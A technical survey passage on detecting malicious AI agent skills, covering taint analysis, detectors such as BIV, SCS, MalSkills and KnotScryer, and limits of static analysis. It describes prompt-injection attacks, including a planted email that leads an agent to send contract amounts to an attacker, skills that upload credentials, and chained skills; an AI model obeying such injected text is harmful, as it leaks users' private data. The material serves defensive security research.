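Suppose the SKILL.md file for notes-backup contains "Upload the settings file to the backup service." A search for "upload" would find this instruction, but would also find "Never upload the settings file." A language model can usually tell the two apart, and it can recognise requests that use neither "upload" nor "send". But it can also report operations that aren't in the text, so its answers need checks that don't depend on the model.

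Wu and colleagues apply three filters in BIV:

- *Echo rejection* discards an answer whose list of capabilities repeats the category names from the prompt, because the model has probably copied them without analysing the skill.
- *Quotation matching*, described earlier, removes the 5.7 per cent of claims that have no matching passage in the skill.
- *Keyword checks* require related words near the quotation when the model claims a high-risk capability, such as access to credentials.

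These filters show that the quoted words exist, but not that the model interpreted them correctly. From "Never upload the settings file", a model could quote "upload the settings file" and report a network send. The quotation would match, and a keyword check would probably pass too. Requiring the whole sentence would at least let a reviewer see the word "never". The record should also include the source line, since BIV gives only the file and the quotation for findings from instructions.

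The panel of language models upheld 64.6 per cent of BIV's findings from instructions, compared with 74.8 per cent of its findings from code. The lower figure excludes the weakest group of findings, for which the panel did not estimate precision. In skills that contain no code, BIV reports 72,042 capabilities that the description declares but the instructions never use, which make up 28.7 per cent of all its mismatches. Such a finding is correct only if no sentence in the instructions asks for the capability, so the model has no sentence to quote as evidence.

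### Compiling instructions into a small program

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, go further and translate instructions into a restricted program that ordinary analysis tools can read. Take the instruction "Read `~/.config/notes/settings.json` and send it to `https://api.notes.example/v1/backup`." Their scanner, SCS, would turn it into something like this:

```python
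v0 = read_file("~/.config/notes/settings.json")
http_post("https://api.notes.example/v1/backup", v0)
```

The variable `v0` shows that the agent sends the file's contents. The language model may use only 28 functions, which cover files, commands, the network, environment variables, package installation, data conversion, other skills, and questions to the user. One function, `attempt_policy_override`, represents text meant to make the agent ignore its rules. The list has no function for deleting a file, so an instruction to delete one presumably becomes a call to `bash`, the function for running commands.

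SCS divides the document into steps at headings, list items and code blocks, then gives the model a few steps at a time. It keeps a table of earlier results so that "the file" in a later step can refer to the right variable. A parser checks that each line has valid syntax, uses a listed function with suitable arguments and refers only to existing variables. If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again. SCS also repairs missing connections between steps. For example, if the model writes `parse_json("config.json")` after a step that read this file, SCS replaces the file name with the variable that holds the contents.

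Explanations and formatting advice produce no program lines, which discourages the model from inventing operations for them. But an instruction may also produce no lines if its action fits none of the 28 functions, just as MalSkills produces nothing when no subtype fits.

To test the translation, Zhao and colleagues took one step from each of 400 randomly chosen ClawHub skills. Two people independently wrote down which functions the translation of each step needed and which it must not contain. They also noted the paths, addresses or other details it had to keep, the connections between operations, and whether the step should produce nothing at all. SCS met all these requirements for 92.5 to 94.5 per cent of the steps, depending on the language model. At 93.5 per cent per step, about half of all ten-step skills would contain at least one mistranslation if errors were independent. The sample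 also came from ordinary skills, so the result is weak evidence of how well SCS translates instructions written to mislead a model.

SCS then analyses the skill's scripts, using a table of 191 Python functions, 91 JavaScript functions and 59 shell commands, and joins prose and code in one graph. This helps with a malicious skill called pptx_skill, whose instructions require the agent to run a backup script on each presentation it has finished editing. The script uploads whatever file it receives to an outside server. The instruction looks routine without the script, and the script doesn't specify which file it will receive. The joined graph links the finished presentation to the script's argument, and that argument to the upload.

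Each value in the graph has three labels: how far to trust its origin, how sensitive it is, and which operations produced it. When values combine, the result gets the lowest trust and the highest sensitivity among them. Fixed rules then check for dangerous combinations, such as a sensitive value reaching a function that sends data. The language model's only role in these decisions is to classify an apparent attempt to override the agent's rules as either a real instruction or just a quotation or explanation.

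On 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, SCS averaged 95.2 per cent recall, 80.2 per cent precision and 85.6 per cent accuracy (the share of all skills it classified correctly) across five language models. These averages correspond to 28 false alarms among the harmless skills, a false-positive rate of 24 per cent. SCS raised 14 false alarms with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 34 with GPT-5.4, although the two models' scores on the 400 steps differed by only 1.3 percentage points. The choice of model therefore still affects the verdict considerably, even though SCS applies fixed rules at the end.

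Zhao and colleagues also ran SCS on 66,157 ClawHub skills. It flagged 2,473, and they confirmed 627 of those as malicious after test runs and manual review. Two publishers produced 552 of the 627, so the total reflects a few large campaigns more than the variety of attacks SCS can find.

### What agents run instead of the written commands

Even a perfect reading of SKILL.md covers only the written instructions, and the agent writes its own commands. Taneja and Weber measured the difference between instructions and commands with 40 skills, each from a different publisher and rated clean by every scanner on ClawHub. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 followed the documentation in a disposable container. One skill's output crashed the test program, which left 39 skills and 144 commands.

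The researchers sorted every command, whether it came from the documents or the agent, into classes based on its consequence, such as "remote execution" or "credential access". Commands that fit no specific class went into a general one, `shell_exec`.

| Agent's command compared with the document's code blocks | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 2 | 1.4% |
| Different text, class present in the document | 92 | 63.9% |
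| Class absent from the document | 50 | 34.7% |

Agents added checks before an installation, changed flags and split one documented step into several. When one documented installer failed, the agent downloaded the file and displayed it instead of running it. A gate that approved only the exact commands in a skill's documentation would have blocked nearly every command. A better gate would extract records from each command the agent proposes and compare them with the skill's records.

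Taneja and Weber qualify the 34.7 per cent figure. All 50 commands belonged to the general class, and none was more severe than what the document already contained. They tested one model on one day, and their company sells the classifier. An earlier run with 93 commands gave a similar share, 36.6 per cent, but they did not keep the program that produced that result.

The way the skills were chosen probably raises the figure. Every document had to contain at least one command from a specific class, and some contained no commands from any other class. If the only documented command is an installer, even a harmless `go version`, which prints a version number, belongs to a class absent from the document. The comparison also excluded prose, so some of the 50 commands may have been part of the written instructions.

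However, the general class is so broad that it can include seriously different commands. Taneja and Weber tried a rule for commands that send data to a fixed address, but dropped it because it matched 4.4 per cent of the skills that every scanner rated clean. An undocumented upload with curl could therefore have counted as general, along with `go version`. They published all 144 commands, so other researchers could extract the type, target and direction of each operation and compare them with records from the whole document, including its prose. That would show whether the agent did anything the document had not asked for.

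## Linking operations into data flows

A script's records can show that it reads private data and sends something out, but not that it sends the private data. This script reads two files and uploads one of them:

```python
notes = Path("notes.txt").read_text()
key = Path("key.pem").read_text()
requests.post("https://api.notes.example/v1/backup", data=notes)
```

The script produces two file reads and a network send with the direction `out`. Changing `data=notes` to `data=key` would make it upload a private key, but the type, target and direction of all three records would stay the same. To tell the two versions apart, the analyser has to determine which value ends up in the request. Taint analysis does this by labelling data at its source and following the label.

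### The taint algorithm

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) defines a flow using three sets: sources *S*, sinks *K* and sanitizers *N*. A *sanitizer* is a step that makes data safe for a particular use, such as a check that rejects file names containing `../`. A program has a flow if data gets from a source to a sink without passing through a sanitizer.

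An analyser can find flows in four steps:

1. Attach a label to the data from each source.
2. Go through the code and pass the labels on. A variable receives the labels of every value used to compute it. A function call copies labels from the arguments to the function's parameters, and from its result back to the caller.
3. Repeat step 2 until no variable gains a label.
4. At each sink, report the labels on the data that arrives there and the path they took.

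Encoding a value does not remove its label, because anyone can reverse an encoding such as base64. Encryption does give some protection. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes an analysis that keeps the source labels and separately records the protection a transformation adds. An encrypted key would still count as a key, and a policy could determine whether the encryption was good enough.

Loops are the main reason for step 3:

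```python
previous = ""
for path in files:
    requests.post(url, data=previous)
    previous = path.read_text()
```

On the first pass, `previous` has no label when the analyser reaches the upload, because it gets one only on the last line. On the second pass, the analyser carries that label back to the upload and finds that the script sends each file's text one iteration late. The analyser always stops eventually, because passes only add labels and a script has a finite number of variables and labels.

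For notes-backup, the analyser labels the environment variable TOKEN and the file's content SETTINGS:

| Line | Labels after the first pass |
|---|---|
| 4 | `token` has TOKEN |
| 5 | `text` has SETTINGS |
| 6 | the request's header has TOKEN, and its body has SETTINGS |
| 7 | none, because the script passes git only constants |

A second pass adds nothing, so the analyser reports two flows:

- `NOTES_TOKEN` → header text → network send to `api.notes.example`
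- `<home>/.config/notes/settings.json` → network send to `api.notes.example`

Both flows go to the same host but end in different parts of the request. Sending a token in the `Authorization` header is a normal way to log in, but sending one in the body would need an explanation. A flow's description should therefore include the argument that receives the data as well as the destination.

The same algorithm can look for other kinds of harm if the sources and sinks change. For execution-aware validation, Liao and colleagues label downloaded content as well as sensitive reads, and report when downloaded content reaches an operation that executes it. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats* also treats a script's printed output as a sink for credentials, because a script that prints a token passes it to the agent even if the script never uses the network.

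### False flows and lost labels

*Over-tainting* means reporting a flow that cannot happen. Suppose a script prepares different text depending on whether the computer is offline:

```python
if offline:
    body = text
else:
    body = "ping"
if not offline:
    requests.post(url, data=body)
```

The script never sends the settings text, because `body` holds it only when the computer is offline. An analyser that joins the two branches gives `body` the label SETTINGS and reports a leak. Semgrep's *data flow overview* lists this among the tool's design trade-offs, since the tool considers every path through the code, including paths that can never run. Tracking which conditions hold together would remove the false flow, but the number of combinations grows quickly in longer scripts.

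Labels can also disappear:

```python
payload = []
extra = payload
extra.append(token)
requests.post(url, json=payload)
```

Here `payload` and `extra` are two names for one list. An analyser that attaches labels to names marks `extra`, leaves `payload` unmarked and misses the token in the request. Catching it requires *points-to analysis*, which works out which names can refer to the same object. Semgrep omits this to keep its analysis fast, so it may miss less obvious cases of shared objects.

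A data flow can also span more than one program. If one script writes a secret to a temporary file and a second script uploads that file, analyzing each script separately misses the complete flow. Liao and colleagues add a link to their graph wherever one part of a skill writes to a temporary file or environment variable that another part reads.

Because labels can disappear, an empty list of flows is weak evidence that none exist unless the tool also reports where its analysis stopped. *Scan Before You Install* marks the analysis as incomplete when its parser cannot read a shell program and keeps any flows it has already found.

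### BIV's combined patterns

Wu and colleagues record each flow in BIV as a triple of source type, transformations and sink type, without the destination. If *T* is the list of 29 capabilities, a skill's flows are a subset of *T* × *T*\* × *T*, where *T*\* is the set of all sequences of capabilities, including the empty one. Notes-backup has the flows (environment read, no transformation, outbound HTTP) and (file read, no transformation, outbound HTTP).

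BIV's four flags for combined actions cover patterns common in attacks. The last column of this table gives the share of undeclared cases that BIV's classifier labeled adversarial.

| Pattern | Steps | Mismatches | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration chain | source → encoding → network send | 2,042 | 58% |
| Remote code execution chain | download → write → execute | 1,199 | 86% |
| Code obfuscation | encoding → code run from text | 299 | 90% |
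| Data lineage violation | undeclared flow from a file to another file or to the network | 140 | 8% |

The names and definitions don't fit the results perfectly. The largest group of exfiltration chains, with 1,204 mismatches, consists of files sent without any encoding, which by definition belong under data lineage. That category instead contains only file-to-file flows, 140 in all, of which the classifier judged about 11 adversarial. This low share is plausible because any skill that turns a spreadsheet into a PDF reads one file and writes another, and its author may not have thought to mention it.

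The three high percentages have the same weakness as the 96 per cent for instruction-level mismatches, because they depend on decisions made in advance. The classifier has rules that label download-write-execute chains, encoding followed by code evaluation, and high-risk exfiltration chains as adversarial. It has no rule specifically for file-to-file flows, so the 8 per cent depends less on such decisions.

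Combined patterns seem easier to verify than single capabilities. The two language models that took no part in BIV's extraction upheld, on average, 77.4 per cent of the combined patterns and 61.1 per cent of the single capabilities, but they reviewed only 42 patterns.

BIV's accuracy in detecting flows also depends on the language. It searches JavaScript, TypeScript and shell code one file at a time and reports a flow whenever a source and a sink occur in the same file. If one JavaScript file reads the credentials and another sends them, BIV misses the flow, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are too low for this reason. Same-file matching can also report false flows. A JavaScript version of the three-line script at the start of this section reads a key and sends data over the network, so BIV could report a leak even though the script sends only the notes.

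### How MalSkills connects files

MalSkills, the detector by Wang and colleagues, follows data across all the files in a skill. It extracts the operations with rules and a language model, then resolves their *operands*, the paths, hosts, commands and data they act on. A points-to analysis traces each operand through assignments, shared objects, function calls and return values, including calls into other files. It supports Python, JavaScript, Java and Go.

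A language model then adds links that code analysis cannot find. For example, it may infer that a variable called `token`, the phrase "API key" in the instructions and a credentials field in a settings file all refer to the same secret. This can connect prose to code, but it could also merge two different keys and report a data flow that does not exist.

MalSkills puts the results into a graph whose nodes are files, operations, operands and values. Its links show which file contains an operation, which operands the operation uses, and where a value can move. The graph does not record the conditions under which each operation runs, because these can depend on the user's request and the agent's plans as well as the code.

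The graph helps with the skill mentioned earlier, in which a settings file copies the user's cloud credentials and a JavaScript file uploads them. Its stated purpose is to collect diagnostic information for fixing remote access, and SKILL.md instructs the agent to prepare a bundle of files for this. Each of the skill's files looks plausible on its own, but the graph shows a chain of values leading from the credentials file through the bundle to the body of the upload request.

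Logical rules search the graph for such chains. A simplified rule for leaks, with `:-` meaning "if", might look like this:

```
leak(Read, Send) :- reads_secret(Read, V), reaches(V, W), payload(Send, W).
reaches(V, W) :- value_flow(V, W).
reaches(V, W) :- value_flow(V, X), reaches(X, W).
```

A leak exists if one operation reads a secret value V, V can reach W, and another operation sends W. The last two lines define "reach" as one or more links in a row. A program applies them until they produce no new facts, just as the taint algorithm repeats its passes. MalSkills has patterns for nine classes of behaviour, including information theft, persistence and file destruction. A language model then uses a summary of the relevant part of the graph to classify the behaviour as malicious or not.

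### What the tests of MalSkills measured

For their benchmark, Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills from the history of ClawHub's archive. Attackers had uploaded many of them repeatedly, and only 100 remained after the removal of duplicates. The researchers added 100 popular harmless skills. The table shows the effect of removing parts of MalSkills one at a time, including the two extraction results given earlier:

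| Version | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Without extraction rules | 27 | 0 |
| Without the language model's extraction | 91 | 5 |
| Without logical rules | 92 | 5 |
| Without the language model's judgement | 82 | 49 |

The last row shows that the logical rules, used alone, flagged almost half of the popular harmless skills. Suspicious-looking chains are evidently common in useful software, so a flow needs further interpretation before it can justify blocking anything.

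Removing the logical rules changed neither count, so the language model's judgement was enough on this benchmark. Wang and colleagues keep the rules mainly to filter cases with little computation before they reach the model. Every version kept the graph, so the model received linked operations even without the rules. The experiment therefore does not show how much the links improve on a plain list.

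The results also depend on the model. Four other language models caught between 70 and 95 of the malicious skills and flagged between 5 and 24 of the harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues then used MalSkills to scan 150,108 skills from seven registries, and it flagged 620. Two researchers independently reviewed each flagged skill, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of 64.5 per cent. Data theft accounted for 359 of the 400. Precision varied widely between registries. The reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 flagged skills on ClawHub but only 25 of 97 on Skills Directory.

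Many of the 220 remaining skills install software from the internet or log in to a remote service, as notes-backup does. A reviewer would have to inspect the code they download to judge some of them.

The false-positive rate in the registries was far below the benchmark's 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the scan would have flagged about 7,500 harmless skills, more than ten times the total number of alarms. The popular skills in the benchmark may do more than the average skill and so contain more flows. The scan gives no estimate of recall, because the researchers reviewed only the skills that MalSkills flagged.

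### Why removing a check can change nothing

Liao and colleagues ran a similar test on execution-aware validation, which has two checks that use links between operations. The *reachability* check runs taint analysis over a graph of the skill's instructions, scripts and imported files, and raises an alarm if labelled data reaches a sink. The *forbidden sequence* check looks for operations in a certain order along a path through the graph, such as a read followed by a network send. These operations need not involve the same data, and others may come between them.

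The researchers tested 500 attacks, built from 100 ordinary skills, and 200 harmless skills. They kept the extracted operations fixed and removed one check at a time:

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 93.0% | 8.5% |
| Without reachability | 79.0% | 3.5% |
| Without forbidden sequences | 93.0% | 8.5% |

Without reachability, the validator missed another 70 attacks and flagged ten fewer harmless skills. Taint analysis therefore caught many attacks that no other check caught, but it also raised some false alarms. Removing the forbidden sequences changed neither figure.

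This doesn't mean that the forbidden sequences detected nothing. The validator flags a skill if any one of its main checks finds something harmful, so removing a check matters only for skills that no other check catches. Four imaginary attacks show the effect:

| Attack | Reachability | Forbidden sequence | Another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | caught | caught | missed |
| B | caught | caught | missed |
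| C | caught | missed | missed |
| D | missed | caught | caught |

Together, the checks catch all four cases. They still catch all four without the forbidden-sequence check, even though that check had detected three of them. If the reachability check is removed instead, they miss C.

Overlap between these two checks is hard to avoid. If a secret travels from a file read to a network send, the read followed by the send is also a forbidden sequence. Liao and colleagues attribute the small changes in their results to this overlap. They removed only one check at a time, so their test cannot show how many attacks the validator would miss without both. The forbidden sequences may well account for some of the 79.0 per cent that remained after they removed the reachability check.

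Removing the sequence check did not lower the false-positive rate, even though the check also matches unrelated reads and sends and so should in theory produce more false alarms. Any harmless skill it flagged must have triggered another check as well.

### Flows between skills

The analyses so far examine one skill at a time, but an agent often has several skills installed and can pass the output of one to another. A skill that reads email and a skill that sends email can each be harmless alone, but an agent with both could leak private messages.

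Combining the operation lists of two skills gives little information about this danger. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) did so for 211,575 pairs of individually safe skills, the number that 651 skills can form. In 22.25 per cent of the pairs, the combined list matched at least one forbidden pattern. Most of these matches occurred because skills that read files and skills that use the network are both common. The paper cautions against treating every match as exploitable.

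What matters is whether the agent would carry data from one skill to the other. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, address this with a tool called KnotScryer. It summarises what each skill accepts, produces and changes, and then links an output *o* to an input *i* only if four conditions hold:

*handoff(o, i)* ⇔ *Compatible(o, i)* ∧ *Observable(o)* ∧ *Controllable(i)* ∧ *Evidenced(o, i)*

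- *Compatible* means that the input accepts that type of data. For example, a skill that expects text can accept a web address.
- *Observable* means that the agent can see the output. A log that a skill keeps to itself does not qualify.
- *Controllable* means that the agent can supply the input. A login token that the agent does not have fails this condition.
- *Evidenced* means that the skills' files support the claims about the output and the input.

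KnotScryer searches the resulting graph under four policies:

| Policy | Starting point | Forbidden end point |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | private or secret data | an unauthorised network send |
| Indirect prompt injection | content from an untrusted outside source | the agent's context or its current task |
| Code execution | code or commands | a shell or a task that the agent executes |
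| Fact poisoning | manipulative content | the agent's memory, settings or other saved state |

The search resembles the taint algorithm, with skills in place of variables. Under the exfiltration policy, it starts at a private output, follows the links and reports a violation if it reaches an unauthorised network send. It drops any path that passes through a sanitizer or requires explicit authorisation. KnotScryer then replays each remaining chain in the graph with an artificial marker to check that data can pass from one end to the other. Finally, a language model judges whether a single plausible task would lead an agent through the whole chain.

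Li and colleagues ran KnotScryer on 13,598 skills that ClawHub had rated clean, and it found 612 chains. They tested every chain in an isolated network with three agent programs and three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1). They planted hostile text in a source that the first skill in the chain would read, then gave the agent an ordinary task involving that skill. On average across the nine combinations, the agents carried out 79.2 per cent of the chains within two attempts.

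In one example, an agent had the skills `outlook-plus`, which reads email, and `cold-email-engine`, which sends it. The user asked the agent to check the inbox and handle whatever was needed. One message, supposedly from a business partner, asked for correspondence about an audit. The agent sent contract amounts and vendor names to the attacker. When the researchers repeated the test without the sending skill, the agent refused.

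The conditions on visible outputs and controllable inputs are important for accuracy. The next table shows the effect of removing either one on a smaller set of 1,062 popular skills, with success rates for GLM-5.1.

| Version | Chains found | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | 13 | at least one agent program carried out each chain |
| Without *Observable* | 126 | 40.0% |
| Without *Controllable* | 103 | 33.2% |

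Li and colleagues also built a simpler method that linked skills by matching risk tags. It produced 829,462 links on the same 1,062 skills, and attacks succeeded in 16.5 per cent of tests on a random sample of 500. With the same language model, attacks using KnotScryer's 612 chains succeeded in 85.6 per cent of tests. The comparison favours KnotScryer somewhat, because it had removed implausible chains and the simpler method had not. The gap is still large enough to suggest that checking for a possible handoff is worthwhile.

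Cisco's scanner, which examines skills separately, rated every skill safe in 84 of the 612 chains (13.7 per cent), so it would have missed those chains entirely. It flagged at least one skill in 522 chains, but such a warning does not show which other skill makes the flagged one dangerous. The remaining six chains had incomplete ratings.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) supports the idea that the combination causes the harm. It tested whether agents would take a target found by one skill and pass it to a second skill that acts on it. No attack succeeded on any model with only the first skill, and an average of 1.4 per cent succeeded with only the second. With both skills, more than 90 per cent succeeded on DeepSeek-V4, and a lower share on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Because the success rate varies by model, a checker cannot predict the result from the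 skills alone.

The 79.2 per cent also doesn't measure how likely a typical user is to suffer such an attack, because the researchers installed the necessary skills and planted text written for each chain. A real attacker would have to guess which skills a user has. No one knows how many dangerous chains KnotScryer missed. It doesn't cover data that passes between skills through shared files or environment variables without involving the agent.

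The agent can also cause harm before a skill starts. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* describes attacks in which the agent includes hostile text in the command that launches a skill, and the shell executes part of that text. Such an attack needs no data flow inside the skill, so even a perfect analysis of the skill's code would not find it.

For notes-backup, the analyser would have to record what the agent can see after the script runs. The script prints neither the token nor the settings, so they do not reach other skills through the agent. However, `git pull` prints messages that the agent reads, and it updates notes that other skills can open. If several people can edit those notes, one of them could add text that leads the agent to use an email skill. A registry can record that notes-backup brings in outside text, but only a checker on the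 user's machine can detect whether an email skill is also installed.

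## Code that is computed or fetched at run time

Notes-backup is easy to analyse because its author wrote every path, host and function name into the script. Many legitimate scripts determine some of these only when they run. A program that several companies use may read its server's address from a setting, and an editor with plug-ins loads whichever ones the user has installed. An analyser that reads the code without running it has to record what it can determine and mark the rest as unresolved.

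### What the analyser loses

| What stays unknown | Ordinary example | What the analyser can still record |
|---|---|---|
| The target | a host name that comes from a setting | the operation type, the direction and the data |
| The operation | a function or module that the script chooses by name | the line, the arguments and sometimes a list of candidates |
| The whole program | `eval`, a downloaded script, or another program that nobody has analysed | that unknown code runs, and where it comes from |

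Losing the *target* does the least damage. Suppose the author of notes-backup wants to let people use their own backup servers, and changes line 6 to take the host from an environment variable:

```python
requests.post(f"https://{os.environ['NOTES_HOST']}/v1/backup", data=text, headers={"Authorization": f"Bearer {token}"})
```

The line now produces two records:

| Field | First record | Second record |
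|---|---|---|
| Type | environment read | network send |
| Target | `NOTES_HOST` | `https`; host, port and path unresolved, from `NOTES_HOST` |
| Direction | `in` | `out` |
| Sensitivity | unresolved | does not apply |
| Location | `scripts/backup.py`, line 6: `os.environ['NOTES_HOST']` | `scripts/backup.py`, line 6: `requests.post(...)` |
| Provenance | syntax tree | syntax tree |
| Certainty | definite | definite |
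| Condition | no test | no test |

Only the scheme is certain, even though the path looks fixed, because the variable could contain a slash or a port number. The request still includes the token and the settings text. A registry can't fill in the host, but a checker on the user's machine can read `NOTES_HOST` and show the user the real address. Both should also check SKILL.md, because its instructions may tell the agent what value to give the variable.

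The *operation* itself is unknown when a script picks a module by name:

```python
exporter = importlib.import_module("exporters." + config["format"])
exporter.save(text)
```

If the format is `pdf`, `save` might write a file, and if it is `cloud`, `save` might upload the text. The prefix `exporters.` limits the import to modules in one folder. If that folder is part of the skill, the analyser can examine `save` in every module there and write a "possible" record for each operation it finds. It also has to include each module's top-level code, which Python runs during the import. The records are complete only if nothing adds a module to the folder before the script runs. Without the prefix, the setting could name any module on the machine, and the type would have to be `unresolved`. The analyser has to handle a function that the script looks up with `getattr(client, action)` in the same way,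 with the functions of `client` as the candidates.

When a script uses `eval`, which runs text as code, the analyser can become unable to tell what any of the program does. If the text is a constant, the analyser can parse it like the rest of the script. If the text comes from outside, Goel, Donat-Bouillud and colleagues (2021) explain in *What We Eval in the Shadows*, any legal code could take the place of the call. A sound analysis must therefore assume that the new code has redefined every function in reach, so that even `+` might now open a network connection. If notes-backup ran `eval` on unknown text between lines 5 and 6, the analyser could no longer be sure what line 6 does, because the new code could have replaced `requests.post`.

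Starting another program invalidates fewer records in the list. Git runs in a separate process and cannot redefine the script's functions, so the records for the other lines stay valid unless git changes a file that the script loads later. The effect of a downloaded script depends on whether notes-backup runs it inside its own process or starts a new one.

### Why no extractor can be exact

Better tools can reduce these gaps but cannot remove all of them. Rice's theorem (1953) states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves that way. Strictly, the theorem is about the results that programs compute, but the same argument applies to their operations, such as contacting a host.

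The argument shows that a perfect extractor would solve the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program contacts a host. Take any program `p` that only calculates and never fails with an error, choose an input `x`, and write:

```python
p(x)
requests.get("https://api.notes.example/ping")
```

The second line runs only if `p(x)` finishes. The combined program therefore contacts the host if and only if `p` halts on `x`, so the procedure would solve the halting problem for every such `p`.

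Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If a function `halts(p, x)` always gave the right answer, someone could write a program `d` that takes a program `p`, calls `halts(p, p)` and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. `d` would then stop on its own text if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

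A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a checker could follow a program through all its possible states. This is infeasible in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

Despite the theorem, an extractor can be exactly right about notes-backup and many other scripts. It can return "unresolved" for cases it cannot decide, and it can always finish with an over-approximation. Exact answers are also possible in a restricted language. If scripts could only use steps from a fixed menu, without loops, and every condition compared a setting with a constant, a checker could try every path. One of the methods Metere proposes limits session length instead. It checks whether any session of up to about 100 tool calls can break the runtime's rules, which is a finite question.

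### Testing Metere's guarantee

The exact set of effects a script can have need not be finite, because a script that opens whichever file the user names can have as many effects as there are file names. Dropping the targets and keeping only the capability names makes the set finite, but it is still not computable in general. To decide whether network access belongs in the set for the two-line program above, the analyser would have to solve the halting problem. So if "effect set" means this exact set, Metere is wrong to claim that, for mainstream scripting languages, it is "finite, computable, and already produced by existing dataflow analyzers".

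Metere's formal condition is weaker and requires only that the set include every effect that occurs. Such a set is easy to compute, because the set of all possible effects qualifies. The analysis also needs only an over-approximation, so the mistaken claim does not undermine the soundness theorem. When discussing the limit on session length, Metere acknowledges that checking without that limit is undecidable in general.

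The theorem states that if the analyser's result for every script stays within the skill's declared capabilities, then no script can have an effect outside them, whatever its input. The proof works through the program one construct at a time, so it needs a sound rule for each construct and a complete function table. For `eval` and similar constructs, the rule returns top, which means that any effect is possible. No ordinary declaration permits every effect, so the analyser rejects scripts that use these constructs, and the theorem still holds.

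That is logically sound but expensive. Notes-backup would fail too, because it starts git, which is not one of the skill's own programs.

The released software is much weaker than the theory because its default analyser uses packs of text patterns. The theorem would cover this analyser only if the patterns matched every way of performing every operation, which text patterns cannot do. For example, a pack that matches `requests.post(` would miss an upload that uses the renamed import shown earlier, even in a skill that declares only file reads. A stricter pack could count any mention of `requests` as network access, but it would still miss an upload through a library missing from the pack.

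Metere calls the software's verdict "conservative by construction" because the patterns assign top to `eval`, `exec`, `new Function` and dynamic imports. The verdict is conservative only where the patterns recognise the construct, and Metere's list does not mention functions that a script looks up by name. Passing the software's 53 unit tests shows that the tested patterns work, not that the packs are complete.

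Replacing the patterns with a stronger tool would help but might not satisfy the theorem. Metere's worked example uses Semgrep, which the default installation does not require. Semgrep can also miss data flows because it does no points-to analysis.

If a skill has a proof, Metere's runtime no longer requires a person to approve irreversible actions within the declared capabilities, so an incomplete proof can be worse than none. The runtime's gate checks only the agent's tool calls. If the patterns miss an operation inside a script, something else, such as an operating-system sandbox, would have to block it.

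### How common these constructs are

How practical it is to treat `eval` as "anything" depends on how often honest programmers use it. The best-known figures are from websites in 2011, when Richards and colleagues recorded `eval` calls in a browser. According to the lecture slides *eval that men do*, 82 of the 100 most popular sites used `eval`, as did half of the top 10,000. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the researchers used each of the top 100 sites by hand for one to five minutes but recorded only the first 30 seconds of loading for the larger group. Goel and colleagues give 82 per cent for all 10,000 sites, probably because they combined the two results.

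*Eval begone!*, from 2012, argues that most calls to eval followed a few predictable patterns and that programmers could almost always replace them with safer code. It presents Evalorizer, a tool that helps them do so. These figures are for web pages, however. Goel and colleagues caution that JavaScript has probably changed since 2011 and that the study did not cover Node.js, the program that usually runs JavaScript outside a browser.

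*Complex Python Features in the Wild* reported in 2022 that the dynamic features most threatening to static analysis were infrequent in Python code. According to a summary by Goel and colleagues, a 2018 study by Chen and colleagues also found few uses of `eval` in 17 Python programs. The 2022 study did find widespread use of context managers (the objects behind `with` blocks) and decorators (which wrap one function in another). Both can run functions without an obvious call, so they may cause an extractor more trouble in practice than `eval` does. Researchers can measure this with *DyPyBench* (2024), a collection of Python projects with working test suites, by comparing the calls that occur at run time with those a static tool predicted.

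Goel and colleagues studied R, a language for statistics, and found that `eval` is much more common in libraries than in end users' scripts. About 22 per cent of 15,401 packages used it, whereas 7,931 scripts contained only 74 calls. Scripts in skills are probably more like the second group, but they import libraries. Python's standard library, for example, uses `eval` to build the common named tuple type. A sound analysis that followed every import would therefore return "anything" for many scripts that never call `eval` themselves. A function table avoids this if its entries for the library are correct.

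There seems to be no published rate for dynamic imports in either language, or for `eval` in agent skills. For downloaded code, the 1,199 undeclared download-and-execute mismatches reported by Wu and colleagues involve at most 2.4 per cent of the 49,943 skills. The share of skills that run downloaded code could be higher, because this count leaves out declared downloads and any that BIV missed or did not assign to a group.

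### What to do with an unresolved operation

The easiest way to handle code computed or fetched at run time is to ignore it. Goel and colleagues quote researchers who proposed that a practical analysis may "pretend that eval does nothing" when it cannot determine the text passed to eval, a proposal Goel and colleagues consider unduly optimistic. Ignoring eval is a reasonable compromise for finding bugs in one's own code, but in untrusted code any operation placed inside the eval can go unreported. BIV has a similar gap, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction misses dynamic calls and reflection.

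Four other responses keep the gap visible or close it:

| Response | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that anything can happen | very many | none, if the analyser recognises every such construct |
| Mark the item for review | fewer, depending on the reviewer | whatever a reviewer wrongly approves |
| Restrict the language | honest scripts that use a forbidden construct | none from forbidden constructs, if the check finds them all |
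| Check at run time | few, but possibly many prompts | operations outside the control's reach |

*Assuming anything* would make the list useless for a large share of skills. In the sample by Pandey and colleagues, about ten times as many listings could run shell commands as received a threat verdict. If a checker flagged every listing that could run commands, at most about one in ten flagged listings would have a threat verdict. Specifications for common commands such as `git pull` would reduce the number of alarms.

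*Review* takes people's time, so the record should specify what is missing. A reviewer can assess "Sends the settings file to the host named in `NOTES_HOST`" but not "contains dynamic code". Reviewers who see too many vague warnings would also learn to approve them without looking.

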